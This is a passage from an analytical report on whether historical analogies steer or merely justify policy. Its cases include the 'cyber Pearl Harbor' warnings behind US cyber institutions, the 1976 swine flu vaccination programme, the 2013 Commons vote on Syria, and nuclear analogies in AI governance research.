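Others quoted in the same article disagreed with Robb. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, argued that any adversary with a strong capability for cyber espionage could cause something that would feel like Pearl Harbor. James Lewis, a cyber security expert at a Washington think tank, took the threat seriously but disliked the phrase. A group he met with had offered a free pizza dinner for a better one, but none of the entries, which included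 "Digital Dunkirk", won much support, and Lewis said the old phrase seemed to be stuck. People who want bigger budgets therefore cannot be the only ones keeping it in use.

Robb's remark is about motives, and a phrase used out of self-interest can still have a large effect. If the phrase brought in money that Congress would otherwise have refused, it changed the outcome, whatever the people using it believed. The sceptics' case also requires that Congress would have approved the money anyway, or that some other argument would have worked as well.

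Three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, reported in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), provide evidence on that last possibility. The experiments described foreign policy scenarios and varied how a president justified his response. Belief that he had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher when he used a historical analogy than when he did not. Analogies worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as the assessment of experts.

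So analogies help to sell a policy, as the justification view predicts. But a president who could not use his favourite analogy could apparently appeal to an expert instead and lose little. However, the participants judged a president's choice from a short description, and a senator who has to defend a vote for years may find some arguments much harder to replace than others.

### Winning an argument without persuading the opponent

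Krebs and Jackson, in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), reject the sceptics' usual assumption that an analogy matters only if it changes what someone believes. They think persuasion is very hard to demonstrate, because nobody can observe what a politician privately believes, and they propose a different mechanism, which they call rhetorical coercion.

Suppose a politician makes a demand in front of an audience whose approval his opponent needs. He describes the issue in a certain way and claims that a policy follows. The opponent can dispute the description or deny that the policy follows, but only with arguments that the audience will accept. If he has none, he may have to give way in public, even though he disagrees as much as before.

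Krebs and Jackson's main example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men, unlike most other Arab citizens, have to serve in the army. Druze leaders cited this service when they demanded equal treatment. Jewish politicians who opposed them could hardly reply that military service did not matter, because their own voters saw it as a central duty of citizenship. Krebs and Jackson argue that this constraint helped the Druze win concessions from people they had not convinced.

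An American senator who opposes a cyber security bill is in a somewhat similar position when its supporters mention Pearl Harbor. He cannot tell voters that being unprepared in 1941 was acceptable, but he can still argue that the bill would not prevent an attack, or that the comparison is wrong, as the defence analyst John Arquilla did when he wrote that there is no "Battleship Row" in cyberspace. Supporters can coerce him with the analogy only if his audience will not listen to these replies either. Coercion is therefore more likely when the audience knows much about the historical event but little about the technology.

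A British debate comes closer to what Krebs and Jackson describe. On 29 August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action in Syria. Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016) studied the vote in *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy*. MPs repeatedly brought up the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Tony Blair's government had defended with faulty intelligence. Members of all parties used Iraq as a warning, whereas Taylor and Rourke had found a party split in Congress.

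Most MPs who mentioned Iraq discussed how Blair's government had made its decision. They wanted better intelligence, fuller legal advice and more time for UN inspectors. Kaarbo and Kenealy conclude that analogies can guide how a decision is made as well as what is decided, a function that Khong's six tasks don't include.

Prime Minister David Cameron admitted to MPs that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, spent a large part of his opening speech explaining how Syria was different, and promised that Britain would not take part in any strikes without a second vote. He would have needed to do this to win their trust whether or not he saw any resemblance between the two cases. But Kaarbo and Kenealy also report more ordinary reasons for his defeat. Thirty Conservatives voted against their own government, many of them from a wing of the party that had long opposed Cameron, and his whips started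 too late to win over the doubters. The motion lost by 13 votes, so better party management might have saved it despite the memory of Iraq.

If Krebs and Jackson are right, a politician can choose an analogy purely to justify a decision and still use it to change what the government does. Evidence that he chose the analogy after making the decision would therefore not show that it had no effect.

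### Four tests for claims about influence

Krebs and Jackson advise scholars to stop asking unanswerable questions about motives and to study what people say, in what setting and to whom. The four tests below take a similar approach and rely where possible on dates, documents and the design of institutions. They were devised for this report and are not an established method.

| Test | What the steering view predicts | What the justification view predicts |
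|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Officials use the analogy before they settle on a policy | Officials settle on the policy first and the analogy appears when they have to defend it |
| Different language, same facts | Bodies that use different analogies build different institutions | Bodies with similar interests build similar institutions, whatever analogies they use |
| Design features | The institution has features that suited the source case but do not suit the new problem | The features suit the new problem or the interests of whoever proposed them |
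| Rival causes | Interests, budgets and shocks leave important parts of the outcome unexplained | Interests, budgets and shocks explain the outcome without the analogy |

Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. Leon Panetta's 2012 speech cannot have led to the creation of Cyber Command, which already existed. An earlier speech might have, but so might many other earlier events. The date that matters is when the question was finally decided, because a minister may choose an analogy after making up her mind and then use it to persuade a legislature that is still undecided.

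Comparing two groups can help show whether analogies influence decisions only if the groups wanted similar things to begin with. In 1991 Republicans and Democrats faced the same facts, used different analogies and voted differently. Anyone who ignored party would take that as evidence that the analogies influenced the votes. A better comparison would involve two organisations with similar powers and interests that happened to describe a problem in different terms, but such pairs are uncommon.

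The American occupation of Iraq after 2003 illustrates the test of design features. David and Prémont accept that the Bush administration invoked the reconstruction of Germany after 1945 to justify an invasion it had already decided on, but they argue that officials also relied on the German example to plan the occupation. Officials modelled the removal of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public life on the Allies' removal of Nazis, and the decision to dissolve the Iraqi army also came from the German example. Noah Feldman, an adviser who flew to Baghdad in the spring of 2003, recalled that every colleague awake on the flight was reading about the occupations of Germany and Japan, and that none seemed to be reading about Iraq.

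Officials who wanted only a slogan did not need to copy the procedures. In this case, an analogy that justified one decision seems to have influenced the next, so the test has to apply to each decision separately. It also requires evidence that a feature came from the source case, since governments can design unsuitable institutions without drawing on an analogy. Much of David and Prémont's evidence comes from memoirs, in which former officials had reason to present their choices as following a respected model.

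Shocks are the hardest rival cause to separate from analogies, because a disaster gives people a reason to act and also becomes the comparison they use in later debates. In 1995 Dutch troops failed to protect a UN safe area at Srebrenica, in Bosnia. Dutch MPs then demanded more control over military missions, and in 2000 the government agreed to a constitutional change. Kaarbo and Kenealy suggest that analogies may turn experiences like this into new procedures. But they also cite Peters and Wagner's study of many countries, which found that parliaments were more likely to have a veto over sending troops where a country had lost wars and suffered heavy casualties. A failure on that scale might produce reform whatever people compared it with. Evidence that analogies shaped the reform would then have to come from details that the failure does not explain, such as which body gained power and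 what it could do with it.

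## The view that analogies are useful when tested, and the case for dropping them

Officials keep using analogies, whether these shape their decisions or only justify them. Some scholars therefore want officials to check an analogy before relying on it. Others think checking is not enough for a new technology, and that at some point people should stop comparing it with the past and study it directly.

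### Neustadt and May's procedure

The best-known method for checking an analogy comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by two Harvard professors, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May. According to the summary service getAbstract, analysts should first separate what they know about the situation from what is unclear and what they presume. Only then do they turn to the analogies that people in the room already have in mind, of which there may be several. The Good Men Project gives the example of Harry Truman, who thought of Japan's seizure of Manchuria, Italy's attack on Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria when he was deciding what to do about Korea in 1950.

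The next step is to compare the cases. May told people to write the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper and list similarities and differences in two columns below it. Anyone who could not find at least three of each should consult a historian, according to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson's attempt to revive this approach. If Khong is right about schemas, the order of the steps matters, because someone who starts from the analogy will tend to notice the facts that fit it.

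The exercise can also make an analogy more convincing. One of the manifesto's authors compared the United States and China with the European powers of 1914 and found seven similarities and seven differences. He concluded that a war within ten years was still unlikely, but more likely than he had thought before making the list.

### The 1918 pandemic and the swine flu vaccine

In January 1976 influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most had a common strain, but four had a swine flu similar to the virus that killed about half a million Americans in the 1918 pandemic, and one of the four died, according to ProPublica's *Our Goal Should Be to Crush the Curve*. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* reports that blood tests showed about 200 recruits had caught swine flu, nearly all of them mildly. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the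 whole country by the end of the year.

Neustadt and a young doctor, Harvey Fineberg, later studied the programme for the government. Their report, Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), makes it possible to sort what officials had in front of them that March in the way *Thinking in Time* recommends:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The virus had passed from person to person | Whether it would spread beyond the base | One dose per person would be enough |
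| Most cases were mild | How severe a wider epidemic would be | Americans would accept the vaccine in unprecedented numbers |
| Few people had any immunity | When an epidemic would start, if it did | The states could finish vaccinating in three months |

The comparison with 1918 would have met May's minimum. The viruses were related, both spread between people, and the population had little protection. The differences were that the new illness was mostly mild, nobody had found it spreading outside Fort Dix, and manufacturers could now make a vaccine. Counting similarities and differences is therefore a weak test. It would have helped more to ask why officials were thinking of 1918 rather than the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which were far less devastating, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. An official who had 1957 in mind might still have ordered a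 vaccine, but would have had less reason to promise it to 200 million people straight away.

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg complain that David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), combined the decision to make a flu vaccine with the decision to inject everyone. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to start buying them within about two weeks, but the government could have had the vaccine made and waited for a second outbreak before using it.

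Neustadt and Fineberg also took up a question from Russell Alexander, a member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, who had asked what evidence would make officials change course, and to what, but got no answer. The experts could have helped with that. ProPublica reports that most of those Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had put the chance of an epidemic at between 2% and 20% in March, but senior officials never asked them for a figure. Sencer's memo called a widespread epidemic a "strong possibility".

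The epidemic never came. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people before suspending the programme in December, after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse or kill.

Hindsight makes this judgement easier. Fineberg said in 2020 that if swine flu had spread, the book would have been about the failure to vaccinate enough people. He and Neustadt also thought that Sencer and his colleagues would have gone ahead in some form whatever they had been asked, because they were thinking of the 1918 pandemic. Better questions would probably have changed the programme's scale and timing rather than stopped it. Neustadt had also studied the affair years before he and May published their procedure, so the case illustrates the procedure better than it tests it. A proper test would compare officials who followed the steps with others who faced the same decision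 without them.

### Cyber strategists and the use of many analogies

Some cyber strategists have followed Neustadt and May's advice quite closely. In a conference paper reviewed in *Analogies and Cyber Security* (2009), David Sulek and Ned Moran began with a history of the issue that listed what was known, unclear and presumed. They then compared cyber security with the Cold War, the American highway system, Pearl Harbor and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for shooting down missiles. They chose cases that differed in whether they inspired hope or fear and in whether change came gradually or suddenly. Each case resembled cyber security in some way, but none fitted well enough to use alone.

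Goldman and Arquilla gave Cyber Command the same warning, that an analogy should not be "used in isolation". Their contributors' other analogies raise questions that Pearl Harbor does not, as Gregory Rattray's chapter on airpower shows. Over the past century, bombing an enemy's homeland mostly failed to achieve what its planners wanted, while aircraft that supported armies and fleets transformed warfare. If the same holds for computer networks, a stand-alone attack on a country's power grid may matter less than an attack that helps an army win a battle.

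Nicholas Lambert describes how Britain tried to wreck the German economy at the start of the First World War, then called off the plan within weeks because it was doing so much damage to neutral countries and to Britain itself. A state considering an attack on another country's banks through the internet might hesitate for the same reason. Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers write that American leaders had to consider delegating the authority to use nuclear weapons in advance because missiles could arrive in half an hour. A cyber attack may leave only seconds, so Feaver and Geers ask how far down the chain of command the authority to respond should go, and whether anyone could take it back.

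For *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite (2017) revised four of these essays and commissioned ten more. In talks with senior officials in seven countries, including Russia and China, they had repeatedly heard that officials there used historical analogies, some apt and some not. The new cases include drones, the railway timetables of 1914 and privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to raid enemy trade. Perkovich and Levite think much of what an analogy teaches comes from finding out where it fails. Michael Warner, the historian of Cyber Command, compares cyber operations with older kinds of spying and finds them alike in most respects. One difference is that the machines that once encrypted and sent messages did not also store them, whereas a modern intruder can take years of past correspondence as well as whatever passes through the network that day.

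This is an improvement on a single analogy. Someone who has read Lambert and Rattray as well as the chapters on Pearl Harbor will at least know that a surprise attack is one possibility among several. But neither book has a rule for choosing when the analogies disagree, and a reader with fourteen to choose from can still pick whichever one suits them. The range is also narrow, since all fourteen of Perkovich and Levite's analogies come from war, spying or the control of weapons. The earlier volume has a chapter by Robert Axelrod that also draws on biodiversity, herd immunity and the insurance industry, which might reward firms for better security with lower premiums. A reader who wants to get ordinary companies to fix their software would find more help there than in most of the military chapters.

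### Hatz on what nuclear history can offer AI

Scholars of AI governance have mostly drawn on one field, nuclear weapons and nuclear power. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works. She searched academic databases and the web for writing in English, then followed up the references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or strategy. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

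The 43 works cover four topics. Some look at the years around the invention of the atomic bomb, when scientists and politicians first tried to control it. Others are about rivalry between states and how to keep it from ending in catastrophe, and others are about international agencies and agreements. A newer group draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations to suggest how governments could make companies prove that their AI systems are safe.

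Critics of these comparisons usually say that the technologies are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics assume that the only use of an analogy is to copy a policy, and she describes three other uses.

First, analogies can supply concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the theory of nuclear arms races with that of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. The nuclear analogy gave them a starting point, but the result depended on a feature that the nuclear case lacked.

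Analogies can also supply cautions. Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, rejected the idea that developers could put off safety work until just before they built a powerful AI, because rivals would probably be close behind. Hatz also considers it useful to find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Finally, analogies can make bold proposals respectable. Governments seriously discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body in the late 1940s, so someone who proposes the same for AI cannot be dismissed as naive.

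Her argument is persuasive as an account of how scholars use the analogy, but her sample cannot show how often it misleads them, because she selected people who had found nuclear history worth using. Her third function also has a drawback that she does not dwell on, which is that a precedent can make a bad radical idea respectable as easily as a good one. Some of the cautions do not need the analogy, since anyone who knows how easily people copy software can see that inspectors will have trouble counting it.

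She adds that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history shifts before researchers have finished studying the previous one. Early studies concentrated on the 1940s, and later ones on the inspections and treaties that followed.

### Where comparisons with places and diseases fail

Betz and Stevens start from the cyber strategist Martin Libicki's model, which divides cyberspace into three layers: the machines, the software and rules that run on them, and the information and ideas that people exchange. They find that comparisons tend to work on one layer and fail on another.

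Officials have described cyberspace as a "global commons", like the oceans or outer space, which no state owns. The analogy captures how much international life depends on cyberspace. But people made cyberspace and can alter it or switch parts of it off, and some person, company or government owns every cable and server, usually inside a state's territory. Comparing cyberspace to a fortress under siege is misleading too. Libicki points out that there is no forced entry in cyberspace, since an attacker can only get in along a path that the system allows. The design of the system therefore matters more than the strength of the wall.

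The computer virus is a better comparison. Like a biological virus, it consists mainly of coded information and needs a host to reproduce. Computer scientists have borrowed terms such as quarantine and immunity from medicine and found them useful. But a biological virus can force its way into a cell, whereas a computer virus depends on the operating system to run it. The comparison causes a larger problem when governments apply it to national security. People write computer viruses, often for political or economic reasons, and governments that treat the attacks as a disease may never consider those reasons.

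Betz and Stevens do not want to ban such language. They even prefer it to military language, which they think encourages groupthink and leaves less room for cooperation. Their examples are mostly metaphors, so they bear only indirectly on historical analogies. One that does come from history is China's "Great Firewall", named after the Great Wall. According to Betz and Stevens, its main purpose is to slow the arrival of ideas that might weaken the regime. That has little to do with protecting machines, although people say the firewall makes the country more secure against cyber attack.

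### Taddeo's case for moving on

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo goes further in *On the Risks of Relying on Analogies to Understand Cyber Conflicts* (2016), which responds to lawyers who think the existing law of armed conflict already covers cyber attacks if interpreted properly. She agrees that applying existing law was useful at first, when the alternative was no rules. In the longer term, she thinks it produces patchy solutions and stops people asking how the new kind of conflict is affecting their societies.

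Her main example is deterrence. In a standard model of nuclear brinkmanship, a state deters an attack by showing that it can retaliate and that it will. Both conditions might hold for cyber attacks, but the model also assumes that the defender knows who the attacker is, which is often hard to establish in cyberspace. A defender who doesn't know this cannot work out what the attacker wants or stands to lose, and so cannot begin the calculation that the model requires.

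This is partly a matter of degree. Adam Segal estimated in 2026 that identifying an attacker usually takes days or weeks, which still leaves time to retaliate. But the threat of retaliation is much weaker than in the nuclear case if the victim may need weeks to identify the attacker and may still blame the wrong one.

Hatz thinks that nuclear concepts work well even when conditions differ, and that they help people say exactly what the differences are. The problem of attribution could serve as her example, because comparing nuclear and cyber deterrence reveals it. Taddeo would reply that officials keep the word "deterrence" and build a strategy on it. She borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of a ladder that one should discard after climbing it. The two positions are compatible for a scholar who notices the difference and changes the model, but they conflict when an official adopts the concept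 without accounting for the difference.

Taddeo proposes replacing analogy with a framework in three parts. Researchers would first work out what kinds of things are involved in cyber conflict, including artificial agents and targets with no physical form. They would then design norms for a stated purpose, much as engineers design a product, and take that purpose from the ethics of data. This research plan does not yet yield rules on questions such as when a state may shut down a foreign server. Taddeo also still uses some analogies herself, warning of a "cyber arms race" and saying that the early rules prevented a "digital Wild West".

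### Whether anyone can do without analogy

It is hard to blame Taddeo for that, because even an official who gave up every explicit analogy would still use words such as "cyberspace", "attack" and "domain". Such labels favour some arguments over others, as Jordan Branch argues in *What's in a Name?*. Dropping explicit analogies might give the ones hidden in these words more influence.

But people can depend on analogies less. *From metaphor to analogy in science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993) compares the alchemists with later scientists such as Robert Boyle and Sadi Carnot. Both groups used analogies, but the scientists had stricter standards for what counted as a good one.

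Direct evidence can also partly replace analogies. In 1976 officials had no swine flu epidemic to observe, but they could watch for new cases through the summer, and the continued absence of any was better evidence than the 1918 pandemic. Cyber security researchers now have decades of thefts, extortion and sabotage to study. There is less excuse for comparing those to Pearl Harbor, although people still have to base their idea of an attack on an unprecedented scale on something. Analogies are probably most useful for suggesting what evidence to look for, and they should be given less weight once people have looked for it.

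### What survives in a speech

Neustadt and May test an analogy by listing likenesses and differences in two columns, but a politician making a case has a reason to read out only one. Experts' caution has not always stopped others from using an analogy. When the advisory committee met on 10 March 1976, nobody there equated the new virus with the 1918 virus, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, but the news media speculated widely about the connection. Similarly, officials went on using the Pearl Harbor analogy after Wirtz called it "somewhat misleading" in a volume that Cyber Command sponsored.

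Perkovich and Levite describe the same thing in the 2015 debate over the nuclear agreement with Iran. Opponents repeatedly invoked Munich and supporters warned of another Iraq war, and for many these analogies took the place of knowledge about Iran. Allison and Ferguson want presidents to have a council of historical advisers. Historians had suggested something similar to Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, without success. The Belfer Center's manifesto gives Ben Bernanke as the best recent example of using history to make policy, because he drew on his study of the Great Depression when he ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The manifesto attributes his presence there to "sheer good luck".

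Politicians sometimes tell the public how a past case differs from the present one, usually because an opponent has raised the analogy first. David Cameron did so in the Syria debate, when opponents drew the comparison with Iraq. Politicians who introduce an analogy themselves are not under the same pressure to discuss the differences.

Leaving out the differences can also make it harder for the speaker to change course. Ford told the country in March 1976 that everyone should have the vaccine, and mentioned no condition that would change the plan. When summer came with no new cases, he had stated no grounds for stopping, and his advisers kept telling him that an epidemic was still possible. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that Sencer, who drew up the plan, could have tied the start of mass vaccination to a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Ford could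 easily have said in a speech that the government would make the vaccine right away and start giving it if the disease appeared again.

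## How the US built its cyber institutions while warning of a digital Pearl Harbor

The swine flu programme was over within a year, but American officials have applied the Pearl Harbor analogy to computers for more than thirty years. That is long enough to check which institutions were created before the warnings and which after.

### From a House hearing to a presidential commission

On 27 June 1991 Winn Schwartau, a computer security consultant, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that government and commercial computers were so badly protected that they were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". He was one of several people raising the alarm. The House's *Computer security* (1991), the printed record of the hearing, also includes material on security weaknesses in the Justice Department's computers.

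The White House set up its task force on critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and telephones) five years after this testimony, and documents from those years suggest the task force had a different origin. Some admirers still think the testimony changed history. Robert Steele, a former spy who endorsed a later book by Schwartau, credited him with foreseeing the danger alone and linked his campaign to the task force.

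In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Two months later President Clinton signed a counter-terrorism directive. According to a Senate staff statement in the U.S. Congress's *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996), the directive required cabinet officials to review the vulnerability of government buildings and critical infrastructure. The attorney general, Janet Reno, gave the job to a working group under her deputy, Jamie Gorelick, which finished an interim report in early February 1996.

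Gorelick described the group's work in *Jamie Gorelick Discusses the Birth of Cybersecurity* (2016), published by her law firm, WilmerHale. The group's members soon realised that an attacker could damage infrastructure through computers as well as with bombs. Their briefers showed them that anyone could find out online how to destroy the control systems of pipelines and transport networks. "This was terrifying to us," she said. The group then recommended a presidential commission. WilmerHale presents the Oklahoma City bombing as the event that changed national security. Although Gorelick was speaking twenty years later, the Senate document supports her account of the order of events.

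The best-known warnings came that summer. On 25 June John Deutch, the director of the CIA, testified to a Senate subcommittee. His prepared statement, Deutch (1996), is mostly about how much government, business and ordinary citizens had come to depend on connected networks. At the hearing he added that some people thought it would take an electronic Pearl Harbor for the country to make the problem a priority. Nextgov's *Deutch favors center to avoid 'electronic Pearl Harbor'* (1996) reports that he said the government was "not well-organized" to deal with the threat and promised to gather more intelligence about it. He also wanted a cyberwar centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

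Gorelick testified on 16 July, the day after Clinton signed the order creating the commission. She predicted "a cyber-equivalent of Pearl Harbor at some point". According to Washington Technology's *Hearing Calls for Ambitious Infowar Plan* (1996), she also called for "the equivalent of the Manhattan Project", a second analogy from the same war.

The Wall Street Journal's *Panel to Oversee Protecting Systems From Hackers* (1996) reports that Gorelick promised a commission with a private-sector head and many corporate members, because companies controlled the systems that needed protecting. If the Pearl Harbor or Manhattan Project analogy had shaped the commission, one would expect a military body or a secret government programme. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the laboratories and kept the work secret from almost everyone. Gorelick took only the urgency from that project and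 based the commission's design on who owned American infrastructure. Her working group had also proposed a commission before she or Deutch mentioned Pearl Harbor to the Senate.

### Persuading companies and Congress

Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, chaired the commission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* lists the eight kinds of infrastructure the commission studied, from banking to emergency services. It also reports that Senator Sam Nunn had said the Defense Department's computers were attacked about 250,000 times a year, successfully more than half the time. That number was an estimate, as the department had recorded only a few hundred incidents and its experts assumed that staff detected and reported about one attack in 150.

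Hardy's *The wake-up call* recounts that the commission published its report, *Critical Foundations*, in 1997. The commission found no evidence that a crippling cyber attack was imminent, but it thought the means to carry one out were spreading. Its main proposal was a partnership between government and industry. Nextgov's *Feds, industry at odds over data, duties* (1997) reports that a Defense Department official praised the proposal at a Senate hearing and private-sector representatives criticised it. Companies remained reluctant through several versions of the Pearl Harbor warning.

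Other officials used the phrase when they asked for money. In January 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned of "an electronic Pearl Harbor". Government Executive (1997) reports that the task force wanted the Defense Department to spend $3 billion over five years on its networks and to set up new centres at the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency. This is what John Robb meant when he later called the phrase a funding term, although the task force would also have asked for money if it believed the warning.

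Richard Clarke, who coordinated security and counter-terrorism for the White House, was unusually open about why he used the phrase. In a speech on 7 December 1998, the anniversary of the attack, he said it was useful "to get people's attention". According to USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (1998), he went on to say that in 1941 the United States knew its enemy and could count Japan's battleships. He said it would be easier to get resources from Congress if satellites could count a cyber enemy's forces. Since they could not, he had to find another way to persuade Congress and the public that countering the threat was worth the expense.

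Clarke then listed the differences between the two cases, as Neustadt and May recommend. Besides the enemy being unknown, he said, the damage would spread across the country instead of being confined to Hawaii, and it would fall on civilian industry, which the Japanese had left untouched and which had allowed America to recover. He concluded that an attack would be "much, much worse than Pearl Harbor". Senator Jon Kyl had similarly complained in June that the analogy did not describe how serious the danger was. Listing differences therefore does not necessarily make people more cautious, since a speaker can choose ones that make the threat look bigger.

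Clarke's four proposals addressed technical problems and had little to do with Pearl Harbor. He wanted systems to detect intrusions on all important federal computers, linked so that an attack on one would alert the rest. He also wanted private companies to do the same, researchers to develop artificial intelligence that could find hidden flaws in software, and universities to train more specialists. He explained these proposals with recent incidents. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to send forces to the Persian Gulf, intruders gained control of more than 20 military computers used for logistics. Officials suspected Iraq but eventually traced the intrusions to teenagers in California. At first only the Air Force noticed, because only it had detection systems on its critical computers.

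The other incident was an exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which a Defense Department team attacked the department's own networks using methods available on the internet. The defenders took days to notice. At the end of 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint unit for defending military networks. Pentagon officials had just watched the services fail to coordinate against teenagers, so they could see the need for a joint unit without the Pearl Harbor analogy.

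Michael Vatis also ran a new institution, the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center. *FBI warns 'electronic Pearl Harbor' possible* reports that in 1998 he told Congress to expect "the electronic equivalent of a Pearl Harbor or an Oklahoma City" unless the government took every precaution. At a U.S. Senate hearing the same year, the computer scientist Peter Neumann said it might take a "Chernobyl-scale event" to wake people up, and another speaker later paired Pearl Harbor with Oklahoma City. Both warnings were arguments for a policy that was already under way. The Oklahoma City bombing had prompted that policy, but Pearl Harbor had become the more familiar way of talking about it.

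### Why the phrase lasted

*Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* (Perera, 2012) reports a search that the journalist David Perera made in June 2012 of a large news database for the phrase and its variants. The earliest result was a newspaper report on Deutch's testimony, so Schwartau's phrase had made little impression on the press for five years, until the head of the CIA used it. Perera found that a Pentagon spokesman and a series of members of Congress used it later. By his count, someone had issued the warning every year since 1998, and the warnings became more frequent after 9/11.

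Lawson and Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* studies the phrase from 1991 to 2016 and comes to a similar conclusion. It holds government officials mainly responsible for driving the concern, and criticises journalists for passing on official claims without examining them. Throughout those 25 years, the phrase almost always referred to physical catastrophe caused by an attack on critical infrastructure. Reporters quote officials more often than they quote consultants, so a study of public debate may understate what people in the security industry were telling officials in private. Still, officials adopted an outsider's slogan and repeated it, often without much evidence.

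An article in C4ISRNET gives two reasons why the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" has survived. The security of power stations and water plants is a real problem, and advocates find it hard to resist using fear to get people to act on it. Academic and industry experts criticised the phrase throughout its use, with little effect. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, an early critique in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the government's evidence was "shaky at best" and that the frightening scenarios had never been more than scenarios.

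Cameron Ross, an intelligence officer in the US Space Force, gives three causes for the fear of a digital Pearl Harbor. He starts before the phrase existed, with military planners in the 1970s and 1980s who studied how to disrupt an enemy's communications in war. They applied the first cyber methods to strategic operations, meaning attacks intended to cripple a whole country or its armed forces, and naturally imagined an enemy doing the same to the United States. Second, people who thought the government was neglecting computer security talked about the most alarming scenarios to get attention. Third, cyber threats were easy to attach to whatever Americans already feared, from hostile states after the Cold War to terrorists after 2001. Ross considers the resulting picture more a prophecy than an account of what has happened.

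If Ross is right, Pearl Harbor was a convenient name for an idea that came from elsewhere. The first federal policy on computer security, which was partly prompted by a film, gives this some support. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his generals whether it could happen. In September 1984 he signed a directive that gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers. The fear of a sudden catastrophe through a computer therefore existed at least seven years before Schwartau spoke.

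The second of Ross's causes matches Sean Lawson's earlier finding in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* that advocates turned to catastrophic scenarios out of frustration that nobody was paying attention. Brito and Watkins (2012) offer a less charitable explanation based on economics, arguing that members of Congress, defence contractors, journalists and officials each have their own motives for exaggerating threats. They compare the result to the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, so they too use a historical analogy.

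These explanations could each be true of different people. In all of them, the phrase was a way to get attention, but that leaves open whether it worked. Four years after Nunn's warning, *The Information Time Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that it hadn't, complaining that people often repeated the phrase but "we have not made much progress". Auditors had just shown that they could have disrupted NASA's command and control operations.

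### McConnell's meeting with Bush

In May 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, went to the White House to ask President George W. Bush to approve a cyber operation against insurgents in Iraq. Bush agreed quickly, and McConnell used the rest of the meeting to talk about America's own networks. He said that if the 9/11 hijackers had instead carried out a successful cyber attack on a single large bank, they would have done far more damage to the economy. Bush asked Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary and a former banker, whether this was true. Paulson said it was, and Bush demanded a plan.

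Of all the episodes in this history, this one comes closest to an analogy influencing a president's decision. McConnell made the comparison privately to Bush, the only person who could make the decision, before he made it. But McConnell compared the danger to 9/11 rather than Pearl Harbor. Bush had been president during the 9/11 attacks and had spent much of his time in office responding to them, so the case fits Jervis's argument that leaders rely on events they lived through themselves.

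The evidence for this story is limited, since most of what people know about the meeting comes from writers who were not there. Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* says Bush gave McConnell thirty days to find a solution, while Richard Clarke's *Cyber War* quotes Bush as saying, "I want a plan, soon, real soon". The only account by a senior insider is from Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, who credits McConnell with convincing Bush that the threat was immediate. Even from Hayden's account, it is hard to tell whether the 9/11 comparison or Paulson's agreement persuaded Bush. Hackers were also disrupting Estonian banks and government websites that spring, so McConnell could have cited a current example.

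On 8 January 2008 Bush signed the directive that launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a set of a dozen projects. Officials were to reduce the number of connections between federal networks and the internet, install sensors to detect intruders, protect the government's supply of equipment, expand cyber education and fund research. Three of the four requests in Clarke's 1998 speech reappear in some form, although Clarke had introduced his requests with Pearl Harbor and McConnell had introduced his plan with 9/11. This is what one would expect if engineers and officials had drawn up the list and their superiors had chosen a way to sell it.

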